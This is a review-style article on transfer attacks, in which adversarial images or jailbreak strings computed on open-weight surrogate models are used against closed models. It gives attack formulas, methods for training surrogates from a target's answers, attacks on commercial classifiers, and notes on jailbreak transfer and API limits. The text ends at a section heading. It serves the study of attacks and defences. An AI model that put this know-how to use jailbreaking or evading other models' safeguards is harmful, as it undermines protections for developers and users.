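# Transfer of Adversarial Attacks from Open Surrogate Models to Closed Models

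## How an attack computed on one model is used on another

In a transfer attack, the attacker prepares an attack on one machine-learning model and uses it against another. The attacker searches a model whose inner workings are open to inspection for an input that makes it fail, and submits the same input to a second model that outsiders cannot inspect. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), an overview of early research on the subject, reports that Christian Szegedy and colleagues first observed in 2013 that an input that fools one model is likely to fool another.

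An attacker computes the attack on one model, called the surrogate, and uses it on another, called the target. In the case that matters most for security, the surrogate is an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, and the target is a closed model, which outsiders can reach only through an interface. The attack is an adversarial example, an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a model handles it wrongly. An adversarial example for an image classifier makes it assign the wrong label. For a chat model, the adversarial example is often a jailbreak, which makes the model comply with a request that its developer trained it to refuse.

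### The gradient with respect to the input

A neural network is a function that takes an input $x$, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and returns an output, such as a probability for each of a thousand labels. The output also depends on the weights $\theta$, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. Training uses a loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ to measure the model's error, where $y$ is the right answer. For a classifier, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the right label, so it is about 0.1 when that probability is 90% and about 4.6 when it is 1%.

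Training uses backpropagation to compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, which measures how fast the loss would rise if each weight increased slightly. It then adjusts the weights to lower the loss, and repeats the process. Backpropagation can also compute the gradient with respect to the input, which gives the same measure for each pixel value. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and uses this gradient to change the image so that the loss rises.

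Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into a formula that takes a single step:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)$$

Here $\nabla_x L$ is the gradient with respect to the input, and the sign function reduces each slope to +1 or −1. The perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ is the largest change allowed to any pixel value. Every value moves by exactly $\varepsilon$, up where the slope is positive and down where it is negative. The whole computation takes one run of backpropagation. Researchers usually give the budget as a fraction of the brightness scale. A budget of 16/255 lets each value move by at most 16 of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital image. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, used that budget or less in most of their experiments, because people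 see such a change as slight noise if they see it at all.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that such a small change can matter because an image has so many pixels. The simplest model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If every input value moves by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, all the changes push the output the same way and shift it by $\varepsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight and $n$ is the number of input values. The shift therefore grows with the size of the image even when $\varepsilon$ stays the same. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so moving each by a single brightness step shifts the output by about $590m$. Random noise of the same size, with weights of similar size, would typically shift it by about $1.5m$ because most of the changes cancel out.

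Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the formula to work, and the error rates they measured support this. On images of handwritten digits, with a budget of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, the one-step attack produced error rates of 99.9% in a simple classifier and 89.4% in a deeper network. That budget is large, but the digits are nearly pure black and white, and people can still read them. On an ordinary photograph, a budget of 0.007 was enough to change the label assigned by GoogLeNet, a much larger classifier.

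The one-step attack relies on the gradient at the original image, but the gradient changes as the image is altered. A repeated-step attack takes many small steps, recomputes the gradient after each one, and moves any pixel value that has left the budget back within it. With a budget of 16/255, Kurakin and colleagues took 20 steps of one brightness level each. They tested both methods on the Inception v3 classifier with 50,000 photographs. The one-step attack halved the classifier's accuracy even at the smallest budgets, then gained almost nothing until the budget reached 32/255. The repeated-step attacks fooled the classifier more often and damaged the picture less. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is the same procedure started from a random point inside the budget. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) argues that a model that withstands PGD will withstand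 any other attack that uses only gradients.

All of this assumes an input that can change by small amounts. Text has nothing halfway between two words, so attacks on language models need a search method that works around this. The best known is GCG, from 2023.

### What the attacker aims for

An untargeted attack raises the loss on the correct label and accepts any wrong output. With a thousand labels to choose from, the resulting error can be minor. Kurakin and colleagues noted that a classifier might merely confuse one breed of sled dog with another. A targeted attack aims for one chosen output, so the attacker changes the input to lower the loss on that output. Kurakin and colleagues chose the label to which the model assigned the lowest probability, which might cause it to classify a dog as an airplane. Searches for jailbreaks are usually targeted too, because the attacker tries to make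 the model more likely to begin its reply by agreeing.

A universal attack is a single perturbation or piece of text that works on many inputs. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) computed one perturbation meant to push 20 images of one class into another class they chose, so the attack was both universal and targeted.

### What the interface to a closed model returns

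White-box access is access to a model's weights, and so to its gradients. Black-box access is access only to its inputs and outputs. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines a white-box attacker as one who also knows the training data, and places attackers with partial knowledge in a gray area between the two. Computing the attacks above requires the weights but not the training data.

OpenAI's developer reference page *Create chat completion* lists what a request to a chat model returns: the generated text, the reason generation stopped, counts of tokens (the word-pieces that a language model reads and writes), and a few administrative fields. On request, the response can also include log probabilities for up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position. It does not include the loss on the reply the attacker wants, or any gradient.

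The log probabilities are not always available either. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the parameters that request them whenever the model reasons before it answers. Developers can turn reasoning off in the smaller GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna, but not in GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic has a compatibility layer that lets software written for OpenAI's interface use Claude models. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, this layer ignores requests for log probabilities and always leaves the field empty.

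An attacker cannot calculate the gradient directly from the model's answers. Backpropagation works backward through the network layer by layer, using each layer's weights and the intermediate values the input produced there, and the company's server returns neither. An answer gives at best the loss at one point, and estimating a slope requires comparing points. The attacker could change one input value at a time and watch the score, but for the 224-by-224 image that takes more than 150,000 queries to estimate one gradient, and a repeated-step attack needs a new gradient at every step. NIST lists methods that need fewer queries and still rely only on querying the target.

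A transfer attack requires neither the target model's parameters nor queries to it. Companies usually guard those parameters closely, as *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) points out, which seems to deny an attacker the gradients the attack depends on. Gradients from another model may be a substitute, and the question is how often they are good enough.

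### The four steps

The attacker chooses a surrogate, computes the attack on it, sends the result to the target, and judges what comes back.

When *Defense Against the Dark Arts* appeared in 2018, an attacker normally had to train their own surrogate. They could train it on their own data, but whether attacks then transferred was partly luck. If they could query the target, they could instead train the surrogate to mimic its answers, and more attacks transferred as the surrogate learned the target's boundaries between labels. Attackers can now download an open-weight model instead of training one. According to *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022), the surrogate model, the dataset it was trained on, and the algorithm that computes the attack all affect whether the attack transfers.

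Computing the attack is then an ordinary white-box problem, because the attacker has the surrogate's weights. The one-step and repeated-step formulas apply to the surrogate unchanged.

The attacker sends the finished attack to the target, but experiments differ in how much they let the attacker learn from the target beforehand. The attacker in *Defense That Attacks* (2025) makes no queries to the target while generating the attack. *ARMOR++* (2026), a study of attacks on deepfake detectors, sets a strict version of the same rule. The researchers don't use the target to tune the attack or choose among candidates, and they test on it only once, at the end, to report the result. Looser rules can greatly inflate success rates. If each candidate had an independent 10% chance of working, an attacker allowed to try ten of them on the target would succeed about 65% of the time. Transfer attacks have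 no guarantee of success under any rule, a drawback that *Contract And Conquer* (2026) attributes to black-box attacks in general.

### Judging the result

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts or requests on which the attack works. For an image classifier, success can be checked mechanically by comparing the target's label with the true label or the one the attacker wanted. A chat model's reply needs a judge, and results from different judges are hard to compare. *Breadth Beats Depth* (2026) uses a language model that the makers of the HarmBench benchmark trained for this purpose. It reports success on the source and target models separately and averages over three random seeds. Gupta and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini score replies from 1 to 5 for how much they actually helped with a harmful request.

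Even when papers agree on how to judge whether an attack succeeded, they calculate the success rate differently. Suppose an attacker alters 100 images. Of these, 50 fool the surrogate, 40 of those 50 also fool the target, and 5 others fool only the target. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a review, defines the attack success rate as the target's error rate on all the altered images, which is 45%. The formula in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) counts only the images that fool both models, which gives a joint rate of 40%. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) prefers a conditional rate, which considers only the 50 images that fooled the surrogate. Of those, 80% also fool the target. The argument for the conditional rate is that the joint rate also depends on both models' accuracy and on the attack's strength against the surrogate, so a change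 in it may have nothing to do with transfer. For someone defending a closed model, though, the 45% figure is probably more useful, since it counts every image that fooled the target.

Transfer rates also depend on which model is the surrogate and which is the target. Goodfellow and colleagues compared an ordinary network with one trained on adversarial examples to make it more robust. Examples computed on the robust network fooled the ordinary one 40.9% of the time, compared with 89.4% for examples computed directly on an ordinary network. Using a surrogate did not make the attack on the robust network less successful. That network misclassified 19.6% of the examples computed on the ordinary network and 17.9% of those computed on itself.

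### An attack that transfers and an algorithm that transfers

A claim that an attack "works on many models" can refer to attack transfer or algorithm transfer. In attack transfer, an image or string computed once also works on other models. In algorithm transfer, the same search method works when the attacker reruns it on another model, producing a new image or string each time. *JailBound* (2026), an evaluation of jailbreaks, tests both. For attack transfer, it computes attacks on a single fixed surrogate and uses them on every target. For algorithm transfer, it repeats the optimization for each target, so the surrogate and target are the same model.

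An attack algorithm can work on many models even if the attacks it computes on one model rarely work on others. Gupta and colleagues tested soft prompts, which are lists of numbers (vectors) fed directly into a language model in place of those it would compute from words. They optimized a prefix of 80 vectors five times, with different random seeds, on each of eight models. The prefixes often jailbroke the model they were optimized on, though success varied widely between seeds. They had almost no effect on other models that used vectors of the same length.

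The same team found the pattern in image classifiers, under conditions that should have favored transfer. They trained ten networks of identical design on the same small images, varying only the random seed, and each reached about 95% accuracy. A perturbation of the raw pixels fooled the other networks about as often as the ones it was computed on, or slightly less often. A perturbation of the values inside the network still fooled the networks it was computed on but mostly failed on the rest, with some success only at the earliest layer they tried.

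An attack computed on an open model can be used on a closed one only if the finished image or string carries over, because rerunning the gradient search on the target requires the target's gradients. Success on twenty open-weight models, with a fresh search on each, is therefore no evidence that an attack will transfer to a model whose weights are secret. Soft prompts cannot be entered into a chat interface such as OpenAI's, because they are lists of vectors and the interface accepts only text, images, audio and files.

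## Transfer between image classifiers and the first attacks on commercial services

Transfer was discovered during work on the stability of neural networks. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) ran images altered to fool one network through other networks. This tested whether the exact pattern of such an alteration was an accident of a single training run, as one would expect.

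Instead of setting a perturbation budget, they fixed a wrong label $l$ and looked for the smallest change $r$ that would produce it, by minimizing

$$c\,|r| + L(x + r,\, l)$$

while keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1. The constant $c$ sets how heavily the size of the change counts, and they searched for a value at which the classifier answered $l$.

They trained six classifiers on MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. Three were linear, with a light, a medium and a very heavy penalty on large weights. Two were networks with two hidden layers, and the last was built on an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input. For each classifier, they altered the training images until it misclassified all of them, then tested the other five on those images.

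Transfer rates varied widely between models. Images computed on the medium-penalty linear classifier fooled the light-penalty one 87.1% of the time. Images computed on the larger network fooled the smaller one 20.3% of the time, but images computed on the smaller network fooled the larger one only 6.6% of the time. Random noise of greater average size caused no errors in either network, so the errors depended on the pattern of the change and not just its size. The heavy-penalty classifier misread 22.7% of the images computed on the light-penalty one, but this is weak evidence of transfer because it also misread 21.2% of the unaltered images.

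Shared training data might have explained the overlap, so they split MNIST into two halves of 30,000 images and trained networks on each. With the smallest changes that fooled the first network, only 5% to 8% of images fooled a network trained on the other half, against 2% to 3% for noise. When they scaled each change up from an average size of about 0.06 to 0.1, transfer between the halves rose to between 22% and 50%, while noise of that size still caused errors on fewer than 3% of images. Changes barely large enough to fool the surrogate transfer poorly, which is one reason transfer rates are hard to interpret without the perturbation size.

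### Transfer between different kinds of learner

Those six classifiers were all neural networks or linear models. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, compared five methods that reach their answers in quite different ways, again on MNIST:

- a deep neural network
- logistic regression, a linear classifier that outputs probabilities
- a support vector machine, which places its boundary as far as it can from the nearest training examples
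- a decision tree, which sorts an image through a series of tests on its pixel values
- nearest neighbors, which learns nothing in advance and gives a new image the label of the most similar training images

They first tested transfer between models of the same kind, training five models of each kind on separate sets of 10,000 digits. More than 94% of the adversarial images computed on one logistic regression model fooled another. For neural networks the rate was at least 49%, and the other three methods were somewhat more resistant.

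To test transfer between kinds of model, they trained one model of each kind on all 50,000 training images and added a sixth that took a majority vote of the five. Logistic regression was a very good surrogate. The support vector machine misclassified 91.43% of the adversarial images computed on logistic regression, the highest rate they report between two different kinds, and the decision tree misclassified 87.42%. The neural network was the hardest target. Depending on the surrogate, it misclassified between 0.82% of the images, the lowest rate in the comparison, and 38.27%. Voting gave only partial protection, since the combined model still misclassified 44.14% of the images computed on logistic regression.

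These changes were large. The attack on the neural network, for instance, moved each pixel by a quarter of the range from black to white. Papernot and colleagues adjusted most of the attacks to the same average size, but they could not do this for decision trees. The attacks on trees changed images by less than a tenth as much, so the rates with a tree as surrogate are not comparable with the rest.

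### Training a surrogate on the target's own answers

An attacker who trains a surrogate from scratch normally needs a large set of labeled examples. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, removed that requirement by having the target do the labeling. Their attacker sees only the label that the target returns, without any probabilities, and builds the surrogate (they call it a substitute) in a loop:

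1. The attacker collects a small set of suitable inputs, such as ten images of each digit.
2. The attacker chooses a design for the surrogate from general knowledge of the task. For pictures this would be a convolutional network, which scans an image with small filters.
3. The attacker sends every image in the set to the target and records the labels.
4. The attacker trains the surrogate from scratch on the labeled images.
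5. The attacker makes one new image from each existing one, adds the new images to the set, and returns to step 3.

The fifth step uses the surrogate's gradients. If the target gave image $x$ the label $y$, and $F_y$ is the surrogate's output for that label, the new image is

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \lambda \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x F_y(x))$$

with a step $\lambda$ of 0.1 in most of the experiments. This resembles the one-step attack, but here the aim is to choose informative queries. The formula moves each image in a direction in which the surrogate's answer changes quickly, and those are the regions where it most needs labels in order to copy the target's boundaries. When Papernot and colleagues queried the target on images made with random noise instead, the surrogate failed to learn.

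The set doubles each round, so 100 starting images become 800 after three rounds, 6,400 after six and 102,400 after ten. To slow this growth, they added only 400 randomly chosen new images per round after the third, which reduces the total after ten rounds to 3,600. They also reversed the sign of $\lambda$ every few rounds, because repeated steps in one direction push pixel values out of the valid range. They then computed the attack on the finished surrogate with the one-step formula.

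Their first commercial target was MetaMind, whose service trained neural networks on data that customers uploaded. They uploaded 50,000 MNIST images, and 36 hours later the service returned a classifier with 94.97% accuracy, but they could not see its design or weights. A surrogate that started from 150 MNIST images reached only 81.20% accuracy after six rounds. Even so, the MetaMind classifier misclassified 84.24% of the 10,000 test images altered using the surrogate, with each pixel changed by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper reports 6,400 queries, but by the doubling rule that fits a start from 100 images, and 150 would lead to 9,600.

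To test whether the attack depended on the similarity between MNIST's training and test images, the researchers repeated it starting from 100 digits they had drawn on a laptop trackpad. The resulting surrogate classified only 67% of test images correctly, but MetaMind's model still misclassified 78.72% of the adversarial examples made with it.

They ran the same attack on models hosted by Amazon and Google, starting from 100 images and using either a neural network or logistic regression as the surrogate. The table gives the share of 10,000 altered digits that each service misclassified, at the same perturbation budget of 0.3.

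| Queries to train the surrogate | Amazon, neural network surrogate | Amazon, logistic regression surrogate | Google, neural network surrogate | Google, logistic regression surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.44% | 96.19% | 84.50% | 88.94% |
| 2,000, with both refinements | 95.68% | 95.83% | 91.57% | 97.72% |
| 6,400 | 96.78% | 96.43% | 97.17% | 92.05% |

Amazon's documentation showed that its service used logistic regression, which helps explain why a surrogate of the same kind did so well after 800 queries. Papernot and colleagues could not find out what Google used.

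A surrogate did not have to be accurate to be useful. Against a traffic-sign classifier that the team trained itself, attacks from the least accurate of three surrogates (60.12%) transferred at least as well as attacks from the other two. Nine surrogate designs gave transfer rates from 43% to 76% under the same conditions, and the worst drop came from leaving out the convolutional layers. The team's conclusion that the surrogate's design had limited impact is a generous reading of these numbers.

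The attack also got past a defense that had seemed to work. The team trained a classifier on adversarial examples with a perturbation budget of 0.15 and attacked it at 0.3. Examples computed directly on the defended model fooled it 10.12% of the time, while examples computed on a surrogate fooled it 38.54% of the time. The team calls this gradient masking. The defense made the model's own gradients useless for finding its errors but left the errors in place. The surrogate had no such defense, so its gradients still worked. Training at 0.3 cut the success rate of the transferred examples to 1.31%.

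These results have limits as attacks on commercial services. A change of 0.3 is nearly five times a budget of 16/255 and suits only images as simple as black-and-white digits. The services' classifiers also misread 5% to 8% of unaltered digits, and the reported rates probably include some of those errors. The most important limit is that the researchers supplied the training data themselves. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) makes the same distinction between two Google products. Its target, the Cloud Vision API, was already trained on large amounts of Google's own data, whereas customers had to train the Prediction API that Papernot's team attacked.

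Copying a classifier takes more queries when the images are harder. In *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* (2025), the attacker has no training data and uses 150,000 queries per target on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of tiny color photographs. That is almost 190 times the 800 queries that were enough for the digit classifier at Amazon. Query counts from different papers are hard to compare, though, because the attackers start with different knowledge. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025) offers a common framework for such attacks, which compares the query budget with the copy's accuracy, its agreement with the target and how well attacks transfer from it. Attackers can copy a language model in a similar way by distillation, which means training an open model on a closed model's replies.

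### Targeted attacks and Clarifai

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, moved from MNIST, which has ten labels and very plain images, to ImageNet, which has photographs with a thousand labels. They studied untargeted and targeted attacks separately. They downloaded five trained networks: three sizes of ResNet, plus VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. They picked 100 photographs that all five classified correctly, so that any later error would come from the attack. For the targeted attacks, they gave each photograph a target label far from its true one.

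Untargeted attacks transferred readily, with the second network misclassifying 61% to 95% of the adversarial images computed on the first, depending on the pair. Similarity between the networks helped less than one might expect, since images computed on VGG-16 fooled the smallest ResNet about as often as images computed on the larger ResNets did.

Targeted attacks, by contrast, rarely transferred. Every image received the chosen label from the network it was computed on, but no other network gave that label to more than 4% of the images. Even when the chosen label only had to be among a network's five most likely answers, the maximum was 10%. Larger changes to the images did not help. The other networks often misclassified the images, but with a different wrong label.

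The perturbations were again large. Liu and colleagues measured an average root mean square change per pixel of about 23 out of 255 brightness steps, while an attack with a budget of 16/255 cannot exceed 16 on that measure. They could also fool a single network with an average change below 2, but those images transferred poorly, much like the minimal changes of 2013.

They then tried Clarifai, a company that sold image classification. Unlike the attack on MetaMind, this one used no queries to build a surrogate, and the team knew nothing about Clarifai's models or training data. They submitted the 100 original photographs and 400 altered ones, and judged the labels returned for the originals to be correct. Of the altered images, 200 were untargeted and 200 were targeted. The team had computed half of each set on VGG-16 alone and the other half on four networks at once.

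Most of the untargeted images fooled Clarifai. It gave labels unrelated to the photograph to 57% of the targeted images computed on VGG-16, but labels close to the intended one to only 2%. For the targeted images computed on four networks, the figures were 76% and 18%. In one successful case, a photograph of a viaduct was altered to be labeled "window screen", and Clarifai labeled it a window and a wall. Clarifai used its own vocabulary of labels, so the researchers had to judge by eye which ones were close to the target. Each group had 100 images, so the 2% is two photographs. The contrast with the untargeted images is still large enough that some disagreement over individual cases would not remove it.

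### Evaluations of 2025 and 2026

Researchers have since published well over a hundred methods for making adversarial images transfer better. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* tests them on the same 1,000 photographs with a perturbation budget of 16/255. Most of the attacks use a ResNet-50 as their only surrogate. The targets include other convolutional networks, vision transformers (which process an image as a sequence of patches) and defended models. The table gives untargeted success rates for five of the attacks.

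| Attack | ResNet-50 (the surrogate) | VGG-16 | ViT, a vision transformer | Model trained on adversarial examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step (FGSM) | 49.2% | 54.6% | 11.9% | 40.0% |
| Repeated steps (I-FGSM) | 99.6% | 36.5% | 7.5% | 39.7% |
| Repeated steps with momentum (MI-FGSM) | 99.9% | 57.9% | 14.5% | 40.6% |
| Momentum and gradients from nearby images (VMI-FGSM) | 99.6% | 70.8% | 31.9% | 41.9% |
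| Transformed surrogate and randomly perturbed images (OPS) | 99.8% | 98.8% | 90.6% | 60.9% |

Repeating plain steps fools the surrogate almost every time but transfers worse than taking a single step, because it fits the image too closely to that one model. Momentum, which carries part of each step's direction into the next, recovers some of the lost transfer. OPS is the strongest attack in the comparison, and its images, computed on one ResNet-50, fool even a network of a very different design nine times in ten.

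The success rate in the last column stays near 40% until OPS. Most of that 40% is probably the defended model's ordinary error rate, because the review's success rate includes photographs that the model would have misclassified without any attack. The targeted results support this, because apart from OPS, hardly any attack made the same model give a chosen label more than 0.2% of the time.

Targeted transfer has improved greatly since 2016 but still lags behind untargeted transfer. L2T, an attack that learns which image transformations to apply at each step, has the best average targeted success rate. With 300 steps instead of the usual 10, it made VGG-16 output the chosen label 80.5% of the time and ViT 41.5% of the time. Its untargeted success rates on the same networks were 95.1% and 63.2%. Four of the five defenses kept its targeted success rate below 3%, but it succeeded 86.8% of the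 time against the fifth.

Some of the reported progress disappears under equal conditions. AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM, which both appeared after VMI-FGSM, averaged 36.3% and 39.9% across all models, while VMI-FGSM averaged 52.7%. The review attributes this to unfair comparisons that left out older, stronger attacks. Several attacks that transform the image before computing gradients had been compared with generally weaker attacks that only adjust the gradient. Many recent methods also average gradients over numerous copies of an image, so part of their advantage comes from extra computation. Some studies even tested images with fractional pixel values, which an attacker could not save as an ordinary picture file. The review's own averages are slightly high because they include the surrogate, ResNet-50. Without it, the average for plain repeated steps falls from 27.7% to 21.7%.

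Success rates are also hard to compare because papers use different budgets. According to *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025), recent work has moved from 16/255 to 8/255 and even 4/255 because strong attacks now succeed fairly easily at 16/255. Rates measured at the smaller budgets cannot be compared directly with those in the 2026 review, which kept 16/255. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) recommends measuring each model at several budgets, since a model's apparent robustness can shift considerably with the budget.

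Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, go further and question whether untargeted success at 16/255 demonstrates transfer at all. A change that large may damage the picture enough that many classifiers do worse on it without sharing a weakness. They propose 4/255 as the main test for untargeted attacks and keep 16/255 for targeted ones, since general damage is unlikely to produce one particular label. They count only images that every model in the comparison classifies correctly before the attack, and they divide the transfer rate by the success rate of the same attack computed on the target itself. An attack that succeeds 10% of the time by transfer and 20% of the time when computed on the target therefore scores 50%. This distinguishes poor transfer from a target that is hard to fool by any method.

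At 4/255, the strictest setting, most targeted attacks in their tests succeeded close to 0% of the time. Untargeted transfer could still be strong. Wang and colleagues studied purifiers, defenses that clean an image by filtering, compressing or regenerating it before it reaches a classifier. At the same budget, an attack computed through one purifier succeeded against others 80.4% of the time on average. All the purifiers fed the same classifier, which must have made the attack easier. They argue that the shared classifier cannot explain the whole effect, because attacks computed through a weak purifier transferred poorly to a stronger one. Still, the 80.4% applies to an attacker who has the target's classifier and lacks only its purifier, whereas someone attacking a fully closed service would have neither.

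## Why a perturbation that fools one classifier fools another

Separately trained neural networks often misclassify the same altered image and give it the same wrong label, even though they share no weights. Goodfellow and colleagues argued in 2014 that the existing explanations for such errors made this transfer harder to understand. Researchers had blamed the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks, or overfitting, in which a network learns accidents of its training data. Either cause should produce errors at isolated points that differ from one network to another.

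Later explanations all start from some similarity between the two models, but differ on what it is and where it comes from. An attacker does not need much similarity, as an example with two linear classifiers shows.

### A worked example

A color image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, here on a scale from 0 to 1. A linear classifier chooses between two labels according to whether its score, the weighted sum of these values, is positive or negative. Suppose every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01 and the perturbation budget is 8/255, or about 0.031. The attacker wants to push a positive score below zero, so they move every value by the full budget against the sign of its weight. The score falls by

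$$\varepsilon m n = \tfrac{8}{255} \times 0.01 \times 3072 \approx 0.96$$

and any image with a positive score below 0.96 changes its label.

The attacker now sends the same image to a second classifier. Its weights are the same size, but their signs match those of the first classifier at only 60% of the positions. At those 1,843 positions the change lowers the second score, and at the other 1,229 it raises it. The net effect is

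$$(0.6 - 0.4) \times 0.96 \approx 0.19$$

so the attack flips any image to which the second classifier gives a positive score below 0.19.

With this many values, 60% agreement is far above chance. If the signs were unrelated, 50% would match, give or take about one percentage point, and the second score would typically move by only 0.017, one-eleventh as far as the attack moves it.

The same arithmetic helps explain why the smallest changes transferred so poorly in Szegedy et al.'s 2013 experiments. If the first classifier gives an image a score of 0.5, an attacker who stops as soon as the label flips needs a budget of only about 4/255, which moves the second classifier's score by only 0.1.

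### Shared linear behavior

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that deep networks behave much like the two classifiers in the example. In their view, every network trained by the usual methods resembles a linear classifier trained on the same data. That classifier has nearly the same weights whichever sample of the data it learns from, so the networks that resemble it also resemble each other. To fool a network, a perturbation then only has to point in a direction that raises the loss and be large enough. Many perturbations meet both conditions, so the altered images that fool a network fill broad regions of the space of images.

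Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits. They computed adversarial examples on a deep network and gave them to two shallow models, a linear classifier and a radial basis function (RBF) network, which responds strongly only to images close to patterns it has stored. When the deep network and the linear classifier both made a mistake, they chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for the deep network and the RBF network. The researchers concluded that linear behavior is a major cause of transfer but does not explain every error that models share. Some of the agreement may arise because almost any classifier is more likely to mistake a 4 for a 9 than for a 0.

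They also averaged the answers of twelve networks that differed only in their random seeds. If the errors were specific to each network, averaging should have removed most of them. The combined model still misclassified 87.9% of the adversarial examples computed on one of its members, compared with 91.1% of those computed on all twelve.

The linear account fits less well outside this setting. If large networks all resembled one linear classifier, an image altered to make one network output a chosen label should often get the same label from the others. This almost never happened in the ImageNet tests by Liu's team. Most attacks transferred to the neural network in Papernot's comparison also failed, including those computed on logistic regression. The account also assumes that training on different samples produces the same weights, without explaining what in the data causes this.

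### Overlapping regions and nearby boundaries

If adversarial images fill broad regions, we should be able to measure the size of these regions and how much two models' regions overlap. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, did this by counting perpendicular directions that each fool the model on their own.

Their method follows from a short calculation. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. Near the image, a step of length $\varepsilon$ along the gradient raises the loss by about $\varepsilon\|g\|$, and a step at an angle to it raises the loss by that amount times the cosine of the angle. If the model misclassifies the image once the loss has risen by $\gamma$, a direction works when its cosine is at least $\alpha = \gamma / (\varepsilon\|g\|)$. The squared cosines of perpendicular directions add up to at most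 1, so at most $1/\alpha^2$ perpendicular directions can work. Tramèr and colleagues proved that this many always exist, up to the number of input values. If a step along the gradient raises the loss by five times the necessary amount, $\alpha$ is 0.2 and there are 25 such directions.

On two fully connected networks trained on digits, an average of 44 perturbation directions per image fooled the source network, and about 25 of these also fooled the target. Random mixtures of these directions fooled the source 99% of the time and the target 89% of the time. The overlap was much smaller for two convolutional networks, the more usual design for images, where about 15 directions fooled the source and only about 2 of them transferred. The perturbations were also large, with a Euclidean length of 5 over 784 pixels, which is a root mean square change of about 46 of the 255 brightness steps.

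An image had to move an average distance of 1.64 in the adversarial direction to cross the source network's decision boundary, where the model changes its answer, and a second network's boundary was only 0.32 away from that one. Training the second network on adversarial examples widened this gap to 0.63. An image that moves by 5 still easily crosses both boundaries, so this training did little against transferred examples.

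Two models can both be accurate and easy to fool without having decision boundaries close to each other. Tramèr and colleagues showed this by altering a task. They trained a linear and a quadratic model to tell 3s from 7s, and more than 60% of adversarial examples transferred between them. They then changed two pixels at the center of every image so that the pixels had opposite signs in the 3s and matching signs in the 7s. A linear model cannot use this clue, because neither pixel predicts the digit by itself. A quadratic model can multiply the two, and the product predicts the digit perfectly. Small changes could still fool both models, but the changes that fooled one no longer fooled the other. The experiment shows that transfer requires the models to rely on the same things in the image, but because the clue was artificial, it provides little evidence of how often transfer fails this way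 with real data.

The subspace account is therefore mostly descriptive. It measures how much the adversarial subspaces of two models overlap, but it doesn't explain why they overlap.

### Gradient alignment and simpler surrogates

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, turned the resemblance between two models into a formula. The attacker takes a step of length $\varepsilon$ along the surrogate's gradient $\hat{g}$. If the target's gradient is $g$, and the target's loss is close to linear over that distance, it rises by

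$$\Delta L \approx \varepsilon \, \|g\| \cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients. An attacker with the target's weights would step along $g$ itself and gain $\varepsilon\|g\|$, so the cosine is the share of the direct attack's effect that survives transfer. In the worked example the cosine between the two sets of weights is 0.2, which is also the ratio of 0.19 to 0.96.

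A target with a large gradient, meaning that its loss changes steeply, is also easier to fool from any surrogate. Demontis and colleagues added a third quantity, which is how much the surrogate's loss at a given point varies when someone retrains the surrogate on a fresh sample of the same data. If the loss varies a lot, the attacker is probably exploiting a quirk of one training run.

They tested these ideas on 8s and 9s from the digit collection, using six kinds of learner, each in a simpler and a more complex version. The surrogate and the target learned from separate sets of 5,900 images, and the attacker did not query the target. When the two models' gradients were better aligned, their perturbations were more similar and the transferred attack came closer to matching the effect of a direct attack. For evasion attacks like those in this report, attacks from simpler surrogates generally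 transferred better than attacks from complex ones of the same kind, even when the surrogates learned from a fifth of the data. The main findings held when they disguised Android malware by adding up to 30 features to each program.

This helps to explain why logistic regression, which is about as simple as a classifier gets, made a good surrogate for Papernot's team.

The formula is an approximation for small changes, and it sometimes fails. It implies that a transferred attack can never beat a direct one, but one did against the defended network in Papernot's experiments, because of gradient masking. A decision tree has no useful gradient, but Demontis and colleagues found that attacks computed on other models fooled random forests, which combine many trees, with small changes to the digits. One tree tested whether a certain pixel value exceeded 0.002, so raising that value from 0 to 0.028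 changed the test's result.

An attacker cannot compute the cosine for a closed model, because that requires the target's gradient. They can choose a simple surrogate without that gradient, but the advice to do so comes from two-class problems with at most a few thousand input values. The formula and the count of directions both take the agreement between gradients as given.

### Fragile features that models learn in common

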